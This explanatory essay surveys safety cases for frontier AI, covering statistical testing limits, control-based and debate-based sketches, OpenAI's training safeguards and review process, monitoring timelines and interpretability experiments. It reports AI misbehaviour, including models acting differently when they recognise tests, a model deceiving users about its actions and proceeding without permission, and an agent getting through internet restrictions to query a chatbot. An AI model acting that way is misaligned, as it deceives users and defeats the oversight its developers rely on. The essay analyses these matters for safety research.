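A developer can make only statistical claims about a large language model that is neither proved nor understood. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use contain no dangerous answer, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean nearly a thousand dangerous answers. She can't conclude from this that the model will behave equally well on unusual requests, or when it can tell it isn't being tested. More tests of the same kind would help, but live monitoring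 and limits on what the model can access matter more, because they work even when the tests missed something.

### What frontier safety cases rest on

Developers have mostly planned safety cases for models that are neither proved nor understood. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause one, control measures may be strong enough to prevent one, the model may be trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers may judge it safe. Capability tests can support the first argument, at least while models fail them. The other arguments need evidence about what a capable model will do or what its surroundings will prevent.

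The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it would complement its tests of current models by sketching safety cases for more advanced ones. In a 2025 sketch by Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, from the institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, a hypothetical company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent won't steal data. A red team (people who play the attacker) modifies the agent to try to steal data, and the company measures whether its safeguards stop it. Nobody needs to understand the agent's aims for this argument, but the red team must be at least as good at the attack as the agent would be.

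Another sketch from the institute in 2025, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, comes closer to using proof. It considers an AI system that does research and is trained through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. One of its four main claims is that a system that is good at the debate game is mostly honest. Theorems about idealised debates give this claim some support, but they don't cover any trained model, so experiments would have to show that a real model resembles the ideal player.

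OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and gets rewards for the results, so it can do damage before its release. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

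The guidelines rely on tests, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since this would undermine the test results. It also wants people to use models from the training runs themselves to attack the *sandboxes*, the sealed environments in which models run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would review a case. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Preparing the dissenting report is similar to searching for defeaters in Assurance 2.0.

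The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the attempt to enumerate the risks, which has the same weakness as the list of assumptions for the pump. He also thinks attempted misbehaviour should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is good evidence against trusting the model, even though it also supports the claim that the safeguards work.

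By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It had also held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without permission. Tests were enough to justify holding the model back, but it is much harder for tests to justify a release.

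Monitoring depends on timing, as in the cyberattack example. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour. The monitoring system uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment the model produces. A classifier can learn that a pattern tends to accompany misbehaviour without anyone knowing what the pattern does, so it provides internal evidence but doesn't explain the mechanism.

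OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, is assessing: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence if models could hide such reasoning. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

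Anthropic has gone further in using internal evidence to judge a model before release. In 2024 it outlined a hypothetical safety case based on mechanistic interpretability. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) then described an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, to see whether the model was behaving well only because it recognised that it was being tested. With these patterns suppressed, the model behaved worse in some tests. The experiment made the test results easier to interpret, but it did not explain how the model decides what to do.

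None of these safety cases or guidelines relies on a formal proof about a frontier model's behaviour or a mechanistic explanation of the whole model. The proofs that seem most feasible in the near future concern the software around the model. A sandbox is ordinary code, and "no data leaves except through these channels" is much easier to specify than "the model is honest". Proving the sandbox property would strengthen the containment part of a safety case without anyone having to understand the model, but the proof would depend on an accurate list of channels. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A proof would have ruled this out only if its model of the network included that route.
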